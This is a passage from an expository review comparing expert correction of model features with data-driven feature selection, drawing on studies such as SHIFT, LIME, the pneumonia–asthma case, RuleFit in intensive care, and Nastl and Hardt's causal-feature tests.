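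The result is less impressive, however, because deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the same biographies worked practically as well as SHIFT with retraining, giving 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* also reports that switching off just ten internal features, at the point where words enter the language model, gave 85.6%, close to the 88.5% for all 55. The bias lay largely in single words, so the task could not show whether SHIFT can remove anything subtler. One advantage of SHIFT over deletion is that the person discovers the fault while reading the features and doesn't have to suspect beforehand that gender is the problem.

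Later researchers have taken the approach in two directions. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) concerns the internal features behind demographic bias in language models, and whether developers can remove the bias without erasing the demographic information. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT. A program takes the place of the human judge and switches off the internal features most closely associated with, for example, gender. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

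$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

The formula uses the accuracies of the corrected classifier, the original classifier and one trained on unbiased data. The human judges in the first experiment scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The automated score is unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tracked four autoencoders through training and found that the scores of two fell during training, even when the program switched off only ten internal features. On artificial data with known true features, better autoencoders received lower scores when the program switched off many features. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the score to evaluate autoencoders. The audit did not involve human judges, so it is not evidence against a person's choice of features. But a developer who wants to use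 SHIFT cannot rely on this benchmark to choose an autoencoder that separates the unwanted information from the rest.

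## The case for letting experts correct features

Supporters of expert correction point out that held-out data can share the flaws of the training data, as the Graham rule illustrated. If an accident of data collection ties a feature to the label, the held-out cases show the same link, so a model that exploits it still scores well. Someone who knows the subject can often recognise the accident from the feature alone, because they know how the records were made and whether the pattern would hold elsewhere.

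*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the category to be predicted. This fault would be very hard to notice in the raw records or the predictions, but an explanation would list the ID number among the reasons for a prediction, and any doctor would object to it.

A short piece of mathematics supports the argument. Let $s$ be the suspect feature, $x$ all the others, $y$ the label, $\ell$ the loss and $P$ the source of both the training and the held-out data. Then

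$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[\ell(f(x,s),y)\bigr]\ \le\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[\ell(g(x),y)\bigr]$$

because every rule $g$ that ignores $s$ is also one of the rules $f$ that may use it. On data from this source, the best model without the feature cannot beat the best model with it. Deletion can still raise a held-out score when training cases are few, since the algorithm has fewer chance patterns to pick up. As the data grow, that benefit shrinks, and the score increasingly favours keeping anything that predicts the label. On data from another source the inequality gives no such assurance, and a model that relies on $s$ can do far worse than one that never had it.

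Researchers still use benchmarks with this kind of fault. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) examined a popular dataset for recognising which application, such as Skype or Netflix, produced encrypted network traffic. They identified each exchange between two computers by its two port numbers and protocol. On average, 87% of an application's identifiers occurred with no other application, so a classifier can do well by memorising port numbers. Many studies also split the data randomly by packet, so packets from one exchange can end up in both the training and test sets.

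### Deleting words from a newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people with no background in machine learning could repair a fault that testing on held-out data had not revealed. Their classifier predicted whether a post came from a newsgroup about Christianity or one about atheism, and it got 94.0% of held-out posts right. The explanations of its predictions included words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

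The researchers built a shifted test set from 819 web pages about each subject. For comparison, they also made a second classifier by removing many of the features they knew would not generalise.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by the researchers | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned little about religion. The cleaning lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on newsgroup posts and raised it by 11.7 points on web pages. A developer who compared only the held-out scores would have kept the worse model. Online workers who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world.

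The explanations came from LIME, which the same paper introduced. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many copies of the post with random words removed and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and shows the words with the largest weights.

In the correction experiment, each worker saw ten posts with ten words highlighted in each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten workers took part in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier once per worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five workers then corrected each of the ten new classifiers, producing 50, and five more corrected each of those, producing 250. None of the workers saw the web pages or knew that the researchers would use any.

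Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds. A complete chain of three corrections took just under 11 minutes of work and removed about 200 words. Of these, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers, so the result did not depend on a few perceptive people. The workers deleted more words and produced better classifiers when a program chose posts that together covered as many influential words as possible than when it chose posts at random.

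The workers could not fit their choices to the test, so this is good evidence that people can improve a model's robustness. But the fault was unusually easy to spot, since anyone can see that "Host" is not a religious term. Deletion also repaired only part of the damage. Even the researchers' own cleaned version scored almost 20 points lower on web pages than on newsgroup posts. The experiment also did not include a program that deleted words by a statistical criterion, so it cannot show that the work needed a person. The later FIND and SHIFT experiments also used human judgments to improve accuracy on shifted data, although Wu, Weld and Heer have warned that piecemeal deletion can do harm.

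A smaller test by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much the explanations contributed. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier that called an animal a wolf if the picture contained snow and a husky if it did not. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it.

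### Asthma and the limits of recorded outcomes

Data from elsewhere could confirm that the correction to the newsgroup classifier had worked, but no such confirmation is available for the pneumonia model that gives people with asthma a low risk of death. The case goes back to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project.

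Neural networks predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death most accurately, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a single weight. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk.

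The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have removed the asthma feature or retrained the network without asthma patients, but they had no way to find other patterns like it. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more aggressive care, and a model could then recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients, despite its lower accuracy, because they could read its weights. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change that weight.

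Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 versus 0.843), and an expert could inspect each feature's curve. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspected that faster treatment explained these effects too. They proposed removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk.

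Past records cannot reward this correction, because they answer a different question from the one the hospital is asking. The hospital wants to know

$$\Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's features, sent home})$$

while the records contain

$$\Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's features, usual care}).$$

For most patients with asthma, the usual care was intensive care, and the records contain few who stayed at home.

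Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die after intensive care and 15% would die at home. An expert who somehow knows this raises the model's prediction for them from 5% to 15%. A standard measure of error for predicted probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. On the recorded patients, the original prediction has an error of

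$$0.05 \times 0.95^2 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0475$$

and the corrected one has an error of

$$0.05 \times 0.85^2 + 0.95 \times 0.15^2 = 0.0575.$$

The correction makes the model more useful for the decision, even though it lowers performance on the test data. Testing on records from a second hospital would not reveal the benefit if doctors there also treat people with asthma urgently. A fair test would require withholding intensive care from some of these patients, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising care to collect better data is usually unethical.

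This is the most persuasive reason to involve an expert, since no amount of data from ordinary practice could replace one. It also leaves the expert's judgment without a check. A doctor may be sure that asthma increases the danger of staying at home but have no figures for how much, and a mistaken edit would fit the recorded outcomes no worse than a sound one of the same size. Whether the term needs correcting depends on the model's purpose. As Caruana (2022) notes, the uncorrected model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens under usual care.

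### Comparing clinicians' judgments with learned rules

In the pneumonia case, the researchers came across the fault while reading the model. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, designed a procedure that searches for such faults and measured its effect on shifted data. They used 17 features from the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients, treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, to predict who would die in hospital.

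An algorithm called RuleFit first trained a large set of small decision trees and turned their branches into yes/no rules. A rule might pick out patients who are over 75, have low blood pressure and respond poorly to stimuli. RuleFit then fitted a linear model with these rules as features, using a penalty that set most of the weights to zero and left 126 rules.

Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco compared the patients selected by each rule with the whole group and rated their risk of death on a five-point scale. They did not see the recorded death rates, so the model could not influence their answers. The task took 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and again by the recorded death rates, and measured disagreement as the difference between each rule's two ranks.

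Clinicians mostly agreed with the data. Some of the largest disagreements led the researchers to two faults in the data. Both involved intubation, the use of a breathing tube, which the records did not include as a feature.

- Staff cannot test the responsiveness of intubated patients, and the database had given these patients the lowest possible coma score. Clinicians naturally took that score as a sign of grave illness. In fact 19% of the intubated patients died, compared with 28% of the patients who had a low score and no tube.
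- Clinicians rated patients with a high blood-oxygen ratio as low risk, but the recorded death rate was higher than they expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the average value of 332.6 stood in for it. Most patients without a measurement had no tube, while about 60% of those with one did. A rule that selected ratios above 337 excluded the filled-in values and so picked out many intubated patients. Above that level, 13% of the intubated patients died and only 4.6% of the others. The clinicians were right about oxygen, and the model was using the ratio as a proxy for the tube.

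Other disagreements came from the clinicians' mistakes. They overestimated the danger to patients over 80 who were otherwise in fair condition, and they underestimated the effect of high blood levels of urea nitrogen and bilirubin. A large disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate a rule, but it does not show whether the rule or the expert is wrong.

The researchers nevertheless tested what happens when disagreement alone decides. In one version they deleted the most disputed rules, and in another they kept all the rules but made the disputed ones costly to use. The general form of the second version is

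$$\min_{c}\ \sum_{i} L\Bigl(y_i,\; c_0 + \sum_{k} c_k r_{ik}\Bigr) + \lambda \sum_{k} \frac{|\Delta_k|}{\sigma_k}\,|c_k|$$

where $r_{ik}$ is 1 if patient $i$ fits rule $k$ and 0 otherwise, $c_k$ is the rule's weight, and $\Delta_k$ is the disagreement between clinicians and data. Dividing by $\sigma_k$, the spread of the clinicians' answers, makes the penalty smaller when they disagreed among themselves. The number $\lambda$ sets how far the model trusts the clinicians over the data.

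Deleting rules lowered the AUC on held-out patients from the original database, but removing the most disputed rules improved performance on two shifted test sets. One contained the same patients after the database's curators had recoded many of the values, and the other contained new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. On both sets, performance fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, probably because the model had become too simple.

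The clinicians' answers also reduced the training data needed. On the recoded data, a model restricted to the less disputed rules reached its best performance with about 400 training patients, while a model with all the rules needed about 800. This advantage disappeared when both the training and test data came from the new version of the database.

Gennatas and colleagues conclude that, given enough patients, a developer who tunes $\lambda$ on held-out data from the training source will set it to zero and ignore the clinicians entirely. Choosing it properly requires a development set from a different source and a test set from a third. Their own study had neither, because all the patients came from one hospital, and part of the shift was a change in record-keeping. The results support removing the worst few rules, but they don't provide a reliable way to decide how many.

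### When labels are scarce

The reduction from 800 patients to 400 suggests a second argument for expert correction, one that does not depend on a distribution shift. A person can often tell a useful feature from a coincidence when a program has too few labelled cases to do so. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones measured the potential gain on 42 text-classification problems by giving the program a perfect adviser, which had seen all the labels and could name the most predictive words and phrases.

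On 20 newsgroup topics, with seven labelled documents, the average F1 score was 0.07 when the classifier used every feature and 0.22 when it used only the best few dozen. With 22 documents, the scores were 0.21 with every feature and 0.29 with the best features, which now numbered nearly 500 on average. With 1,000 documents, using all the features worked better. The comparison favoured the restricted classifier, because the researchers picked the best number of features for each problem after seeing the results. Even so, restricting the features clearly helped most when there were few labelled documents and hurt performance when there were many.

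Advice from real people followed a similar pattern. Participants made many mistakes, as only about 58% of the words they marked as relevant were among the 20 most predictive. When the task was to tell posts about cars from posts about motorcycles, their advice raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.60 with seven labelled documents, but only from 0.71 to 0.73 with 22. The gain lasted longer on some other topics, such as Middle East politics, where F1 rose by 0.15 with seven documents and by 0.17 with 22.

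In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) had people correct a classifier as it learned, whereas Raghavan and colleagues had replayed recorded judgments in simulated sessions. Kulesza's team asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. The program started with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 unlabelled messages were available. For half an hour, 37 participants could only label messages, while the other 40 used EluciDebug, which also explained its predictions and let them add words, remove words or change a word's importance.

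EluciDebug estimated how likely a word $w$ is in folder $c$ from

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_{v}\,(p_{vc} + F_{vc})}$$

where $F_{wc}$ counts how often the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages. The number $p_{wc}$ is normally 1 and keeps unseen words from getting a probability of zero. When a user dragged a word's bar upwards, EluciDebug increased $p_{wc}$, as if the word had occurred more often. Suppose "goalie" has occurred once in the hockey folder and the denominator is 100. Its probability is then 2%. Raising $p_{wc}$ from 1 to 9 makes it 10/108, or about 9%. The program also adjusted $p_{wc}$ as new labels came in, so that they did not gradually drown out the user's opinion.

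Participants in the EluciDebug group each added about 35 words, removed eight and labelled 47 messages, while those in the other group each labelled 182. The EluciDebug group's final classifiers had an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 for the group that only labelled. The EluciDebug group also scored 52% higher on a test of understanding how the program made its predictions.

The comparison favoured EluciDebug in one respect, because the label-only classifier used just ten words at a time, which the program chose automatically. When the researchers later retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. It had labelled almost four times as many messages, and with all the words available, those labels helped more than the corrections. After equal numbers of actions, however, the label-only group never did better.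 Correcting features was a good use of time when people could do little labelling, but it was a poor substitute for labels when those were quick to provide.

These experiments drew all their messages from the same collections, so they support expert correction as a way to save effort but do not show whether the corrected models would stay accurate for longer or work better on messages from other sources. Labels also become cheaper or more plentiful over time, which weakens the argument from saved effort but not the argument from distribution shift.

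### A correction loop at an electricity company

Coma-Puig and Carmona describe a loop in use at a Spanish utility that searches for electricity theft and other unbilled consumption. The region in their case study has more than a million customers. The labels came from past inspections, which had found about 10,500 cases of unbilled energy and almost 300,000 customers with nothing wrong. The company had chosen whom to inspect, so the data contained too many repeat offenders and too few customers from areas it had seldom visited. Earlier versions of the system had worked well in some campaigns and poorly in others.

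Their model predicts how many kilowatt-hours an inspection would recover, and the company visits the customers with the highest predictions. A ranking score measures how well the model orders customers, with 1 for a perfect order and the most credit for placing large recoveries near the top. The researchers used Shapley values to inspect the model and made three changes to illustrate what a company specialist would do.

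| Model | Change from the model before | Ranking score, development set | Energy recovered from top 200, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.44 | 249,243 kWh |
| 2 | Largest label cut from 260,000 to 66,000 kWh | 0.43 | – |
| 3 | Number of threats against technicians dropped | 0.42 | – |
| 4 | Number of past fraud cases in the zone dropped | 0.44 | 257,039 kWh |

The researchers made the first change after noticing an odd attribution. For one customer, the time since the last inconclusive visit added about 25,000 kWh to the prediction, roughly ten times as much as for any other customer. They could think of no reason for this and traced it to a single case, in which the company had recovered 260,000 kWh. The next largest recovery was about 50,000 kWh, and a typical household uses 3,500 kWh a year. They reduced the label to about a quarter of its original value, which was still the largest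 in the data, and the highest attributions fell from around 30,000 kWh to 5,000 kWh.

Next they dropped the number of times a customer had threatened a technician, because it barely affected the predictions. Last, they dropped the total number of fraud cases in the customer's zone. It overlapped with the number of cases in the past year, and its effect was harder to interpret, since a high total sometimes raised the prediction and sometimes lowered it.

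The loop exposed a real problem in the data and produced a simpler model with no visible drawback. The researchers also conclude that the final model is more accurate and more robust, but the results do not establish this.

- **The gain is small.** The final model recovered 7,796 kWh more, an increase of 3%, or about what two households use in a year. One theft of 50,000 kWh that moved into or out of the top 200 would change the total by more than six times as much. The researchers report a single random split of the data, with no estimate of how much the result would vary with another.
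- **The test data were not shifted.** The researchers split the cases at random, without regard to date, because a split by date could have filled the test set with repeat offenders. The test set therefore shares the biases of the company's past inspections, and the case for the corrections was that they would help with customers unlike those already inspected.
- **The test set influenced a correction.** To decide which of the two fraud counts to drop, the researchers looked at attributions for the top 200 customers in the test set, the same group whose recovered energy they then reported.
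- **The stopping rule was loose.** The ranking score was not supposed to fall between rounds, but the researchers counted only a drop of at least 0.1 as a real one. A fall from 0.44 to 0.35 would have passed.

They also describe the loop as a way to get a fairer model but did not measure fairness. Fairness matters here because the full system uses information about customers' areas, on the assumption that people in poorer regions may commit more fraud. A correction could change how often honest customers in those regions receive a visit, and neither the ranking score nor the recovered energy would show this.

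The case is also an imperfect example of correcting a classifier, because the model predicts an amount and ranks customers by it, and the most consequential change was to a label rather than a feature. Dropping the two features probably made the model easier to understand, but the researchers measured recovered energy only before the first change and after the last, so it is unclear which change produced the gain.

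### Two recent hospital studies

Two later studies applied Gennatas and colleagues' method and tested the results at a second site. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict when doctors could safely remove a child's breathing tube. They trained RuleFit on data from one children's intensive-care unit and obtained 46 rules. Twenty-five clinicians, including doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, each took about 20 minutes to rate the rules.

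Removing the three most disputed rules lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814 on later patients from the same unit, a difference that could be due to chance. At a second unit, which had more injured children and fewer with lung disease, the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.799 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.002 to 0.013). All seven versions of the correction that the researchers tried did slightly worse at the first unit and slightly better at the second.

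The most disputed rule shows how an expert can be right to doubt a pattern that has no exceptions in the training data. The rule selected certain children 12 hours after intubation. In the training data, none of them had the tube successfully removed within the next 12 hours, but the clinicians thought their chances were good. At the second unit, 40% of such children did have it successfully removed. The clinicians may have been partly lucky, because Digitale and colleagues suspect that the wording about hours confused them.

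An increase of about 0.007 means that the model correctly orders about seven more of every 1,000 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful case. Digitale and colleagues say this is unlikely to matter clinically. They also had no separate development set from another site, so they could not choose how many rules to remove before looking at the test results. The two units belong to the same academic medical centre, and the corrections might have helped more at a less similar hospital.

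Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, gave experts a larger role. Their system monitors the heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen of intensive-care patients and warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure or oxygen within the next three hours. They trained a random forest, a large ensemble of decision trees, on data from a hospital in Guangzhou and reduced it to 389 rules. Three clinicians scored each rule for plausibility, and 180 rules remained. A panel of 15 then changed each rule's conditions after reviewing cases in which it had raised an alarm, and a program reset the numerical thresholds.

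On held-out patients in Guangzhou, the F1 score rose from 0.52 with the 389 rules to 0.56 with the corrected ones. On patients from the Boston hospital, the corrected rules scored 0.53, while the random forest scored 0.46 with its standard alarm threshold and 0.48 with a tuned one. The experts had seen only training data from Guangzhou, so they could not have fitted their changes to the Boston patients.

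It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the experts. The Boston comparison uses the random forest as its baseline, not the 389 rules before the experts changed them, so the pruning and the new thresholds may account for part of the improvement. The selection step is also puzzling. The researchers write that they excluded rules with both the lowest plausibility score and an accuracy in the bottom third, which would remove at most 130 of the 389 rules and leave at least 259, but they kept 180.

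Despite its higher F1 score, the corrected system caught fewer of the 2,529 emergencies in Boston than the tuned random forest did. It caught 1,045, while the random forest caught 1,109 with more false alarms. The corrected system also gave a median warning of 20 minutes, compared with 40 for the random forest. The researchers suggest that the clinicians' rules were conservative, which would explain why the corrected system's alarms were more often right and came later.

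## The case for keeping the features the data support

People who prefer to let the data choose the features argue that mixed results like those of the two hospital studies arise because experts judge features one at a time, while models combine them. A feature that looks wrong to an expert may therefore still carry useful information.

Suppose a hospital uses two machines to measure a substance in the blood. On the first, healthy patients have a reading of 100 and sick patients 120. The second reads 20 units too high, giving 120 and 140. Half of the patients are sick, and each machine tests half of each group. Knowing only which machine tested a patient doesn't help predict who is sick, and a doctor who saw the machine's ID number in an explanation might well delete it as an administrative detail. But without it, a reading of 120 could come from a sick patient on the first machine or a healthy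 patient on the second. Half of all patients have that reading, so the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. An ordinary attribution would give the machine's ID a score without showing that it is useful only for correcting the blood reading.

Deleting a feature also changes how the model uses the remaining ones, so a series of sensible deletions can still produce a worse model. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) named this danger in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, a study of how people choose features and how their choices affect a classifier.

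### How people weigh a score against their own beliefs

In the first study, 100 online workers helped a program classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each worker saw 56 words, one at a time, and marked each as relevant or irrelevant. Each word appeared with ten snippets from reviews and two scores, presented as estimates of how well the program would do with and without the word. The researchers had made up the scores and balanced them so that strongly emotional words were as likely to get a bad score as a good one. "Amazing", for example, had a score of 52 with the word and 94 without it.

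As a measure of the workers' prior beliefs, Wu and colleagues took each word's emotional strength from a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative. They then fitted an equation to the answers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.301 + 1.061\,\Delta S + 3.464\,|P| - 0.621\,\Delta S\,|P|$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a worker marks the word as relevant, $\Delta S$ is the score with the word minus the score without it, and $|P|$ is the word's emotional strength. The researchers rescaled $\Delta S$ and $|P|$ to make them comparable. When both are zero, the probability is 21%. Raising only the score difference by one unit increases the probability to 44%, while raising only the emotional strength by one unit increases it to 90%. The workers therefore weighted their own beliefs roughly three times as heavily as the feedback. Because the last term is negative, the score had less influence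 on decisions about strongly emotional words.

This doesn't show that the workers chose badly. The instructions warned them that the scores could be wrong, and someone who still believes that "amazing" is useful for judging reviews is probably right.

### What the choices did to a real classifier

The second study used a real classifier and real scores. Its 25 participants came from a university and had taken a machine-learning course or built models. They were not film experts, but the task requires little more than good English. Each participant's classifier was a random forest trained on 400 reviews, with another 100 as the development set. It started with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features, and the participant judged the 56 most informative in the training data.

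For each word, the program trained one classifier with it and one without it, and showed each one's F1 score on the development set. If the participant marked the word as not relevant, the program removed it before the next word, so earlier choices affected later scores. On average, participants removed 28 of the 56 words. The development score was higher without the word for only about half of these removals. An equation fitted to the participants' decisions gave weights of 3.270 for emotional strength and 1.099 for the score, almost the same as for the online workers.

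| Average F1 | Before | After 56 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Development set (100 reviews) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set (2,500 reviews) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The development score improved by four points, but the test score fell slightly, and Wu and colleagues could not distinguish its average change from zero (p = 0.23). That result is hard to reconcile with the standard deviation they report for the change, 0.019 across 25 participants. That deviation implies a standard error of about 0.004, which would make a fall of 0.011 look like real harm. Either way, the study gives no sign of a benefit. Some participants ended up with a better classifier, but its score had gone up and down along the way, and the researchers found nothing in those participants' choices that explained the success.

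A development set of 100 reviews is too small to guide decisions about single words. If a classifier's true accuracy is 77%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{100}} \approx 0.042,$$

or about four points. The differences between the two scores on the screen averaged between four and five points. (The study used F1, which has no equally simple formula but should vary by a similar amount here.)

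Comparing two classifiers on the same 100 reviews is more reliable than testing each on a different 100, because they get mostly the same reviews right. If removing a word corrects seven predictions and introduces three errors, accuracy rises by four points. The standard error of this difference is about three points, compared with six for separate sets of reviews. But ten coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time, so participants who followed the scores would often have been responding to random variation.

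### Replacing the person with a program

Real participants get tired, so their decisions might have stopped too early to help. Wu and colleagues therefore simulated users who kept proposing changes until the program had rejected 1,000 in a row. One kind of user followed only the emotional strength of words, another only the development score, and a third combined them in the proportions found among the practitioners. The users also differed in the kind of change they made:

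- Some deleted features.
- Some replaced a word with phrases that contained it, since "destroy" means something different in "destroy terrorism" and "destroy the movie".
- Some went through the misclassified documents and changed features until each one came out right.

The researchers tested every combination of the three ways of deciding and three kinds of change on film reviews, tweets and emails, using 500, 1,000 or 5,000 labelled texts, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. They repeated each setup 100 times, for a total of 97,200 runs. None of the ways of deciding or kinds of change significantly changed the average test score.

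The averages combine gains and losses. The simulated users slightly improved the classifiers for film reviews and slightly worsened those for tweets and spam. They helped a little with 500 labelled texts, made no clear difference with 1,000 and did harm with 5,000. The changes were usually small, with a standard deviation of about two F1 points at 500 texts and one at 5,000. Raghavan and colleagues likewise found in experiments that people's advice about words was most useful when labels were scarce.

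The users also helped when the regularisation penalty was far too strong for the model to learn much from the data, which left plenty of room for improvement. But these classifiers were still poor after the changes, and a developer would do better to weaken the penalty than to ask someone to choose words.

A simulated user has no knowledge beyond a dictionary. The dictionary rated "Oscar" as neutral, for example, although any filmgoer would know that the word is a good sign in a review. The simulations are therefore good evidence against piecemeal changes guided by a crude rule or a noisy score, but they cannot show what someone who knows the subject would achieve.

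### What these studies could not detect

The main objection to using these results against expert correction is that all the test data came from the same source as the training data, so the test could not show the benefit of removing a feature that would fail on data from other sources. The cleaned newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues would have looked like a failure on such a test.

The participants also had little to correct. The most informative words in film reviews are mostly ones like "awful" and "best", which would be useful in reviews from any source. The film reviews had no equivalent of the word "Host" in the newsgroup posts.

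A third difference is that participants saw scores and snippets but nothing about how the classifier used a word. Wu and colleagues accept that explanations might have led to better decisions, and point to EluciDebug, whose users generally improved their classifiers as they gave more feedback. They also stress that their results cover only one activity, choosing low-level features for text classifiers, and suggest that people could contribute more by checking the quality of the training data or analysing the model's errors.

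### Causal features in new places

A stronger test of the data-driven view has to use shifted data. Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran such a test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered different places or groups of people, so Nastl and Hardt could train a model on some and test it on others.

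The test assumed that causes should be more dependable than other features. If smoking contributes to a disease in one region, it should do so in the next, whereas a mere correlation may disappear. An expert who keeps the causes and removes the other features should therefore get a model that works better in new settings. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of every task by consulting published research, government institutions and, for some of the medical data, a practitioner. The result below is for a model that predicts whether someone has a diagnosis of diabetes.

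| Group | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly influences the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | Includes the causal features and adds those that may also be effects of the outcome, or that plausibly influence it | Adds obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health services |
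| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly influences the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

Of the 25 features, four were causal, 17 were arguably causal (including those four) and six were anti-causal. Current smoking is only arguably causal because people with diabetes have a reason to quit. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

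The researchers trained about 42,000 models with a wide range of algorithms. For each algorithm and group of features, they selected the model that did best on validation data from the training source and tested it on data from the same source and from elsewhere. In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature had the highest accuracy on both kinds of test data, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with the causal features came last.

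In seven tasks, the model with all features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal model when applied in a new setting. The causal model lost less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, and there it had learned to give everyone the more common label, so its predictions did not depend on the patient's features.

The anti-causal features most clearly support the argument about combinations. In all five tasks that had them, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy on the shifted data. A model that used only the anti-causal features did no better on data from the training source than one that always gives the same answer, and in two of the five tasks it did extremely badly on data from other sources. An expert who judged these features as a group would therefore have good reason to remove them, and would lose the accuracy they add in combination.

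Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in their sorting could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and drew 500 random subsets of the features for every task. Almost none of the smaller sets beat the full set on shifted data. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. The random subsets that did better there all lacked the feature for the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That is one of the most obviously causal features in the study, so an expert would have been very unlikely to remove it.

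### How far the result applies to expert correction

The people who chose these features applied a general rule to a list, without looking at an explanation of any model. This is a much more drastic change than a typical correction. For predicting death in hospital, the rule kept five of 7,491 features. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label, so the comparison partly shows that a model needs enough information to work with. A doctor who removes two suspicious features and keeps the other 7,489 is doing something different. The random subsets don't imitate that choice either, because the doctor doesn't choose at random.

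The shifts were also natural and often mild. The authors say that their results do not contradict the theory behind causal features but suggest that its assumptions seldom hold in data of this kind. In their experiments with artificial data, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They offer a simple explanation for why using all the features works better. If two places differ only in how common each kind of person is, and people of the same kind have the same outcomes in both, the best possible classifier in one place is also the best in the other.

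That condition fails in the pneumonia case, where the hospital wants to know what would happen to patients with asthma under different care. Nastl and Hardt say that causal methods may be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital. Their study is therefore a good reason not to delete every feature that isn't a cause, but it is weak evidence against correcting a feature with a known fault.

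### Rebuttals and newer results

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the 16 tasks were not a fair test of causal theory. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all features, they found that many of the features labeled causal were among the least stable. In the income task, for example, place of birth and race had a very different relationship to income in the new data. Many of the non-causal features had hardly changed. They conclude that either the features were sorted incorrectly or unmeasured factors had distorted the relationships. In an artificial example where the non-causal relationships reversed, the causal model performed better.

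This explains why the causal features did badly, but it gives experts little reassurance. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features carefully, using published research, but their judgement about causes did not identify the features that would remain reliable. If knowledge of causes is a poor guide to stability, a doctor or inspector needs some other reason to think that a feature will fail, such as knowing how the records were produced.

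*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks with the same groups of features. The table shows average accuracy on data from the training source, followed by accuracy on shifted data.

| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 81.2% / 69.9% | 84.8% / 76.7% | 85.2% / 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5% / 69.7% | 81.9% / 73.8% | 83.6% / 73.3% |

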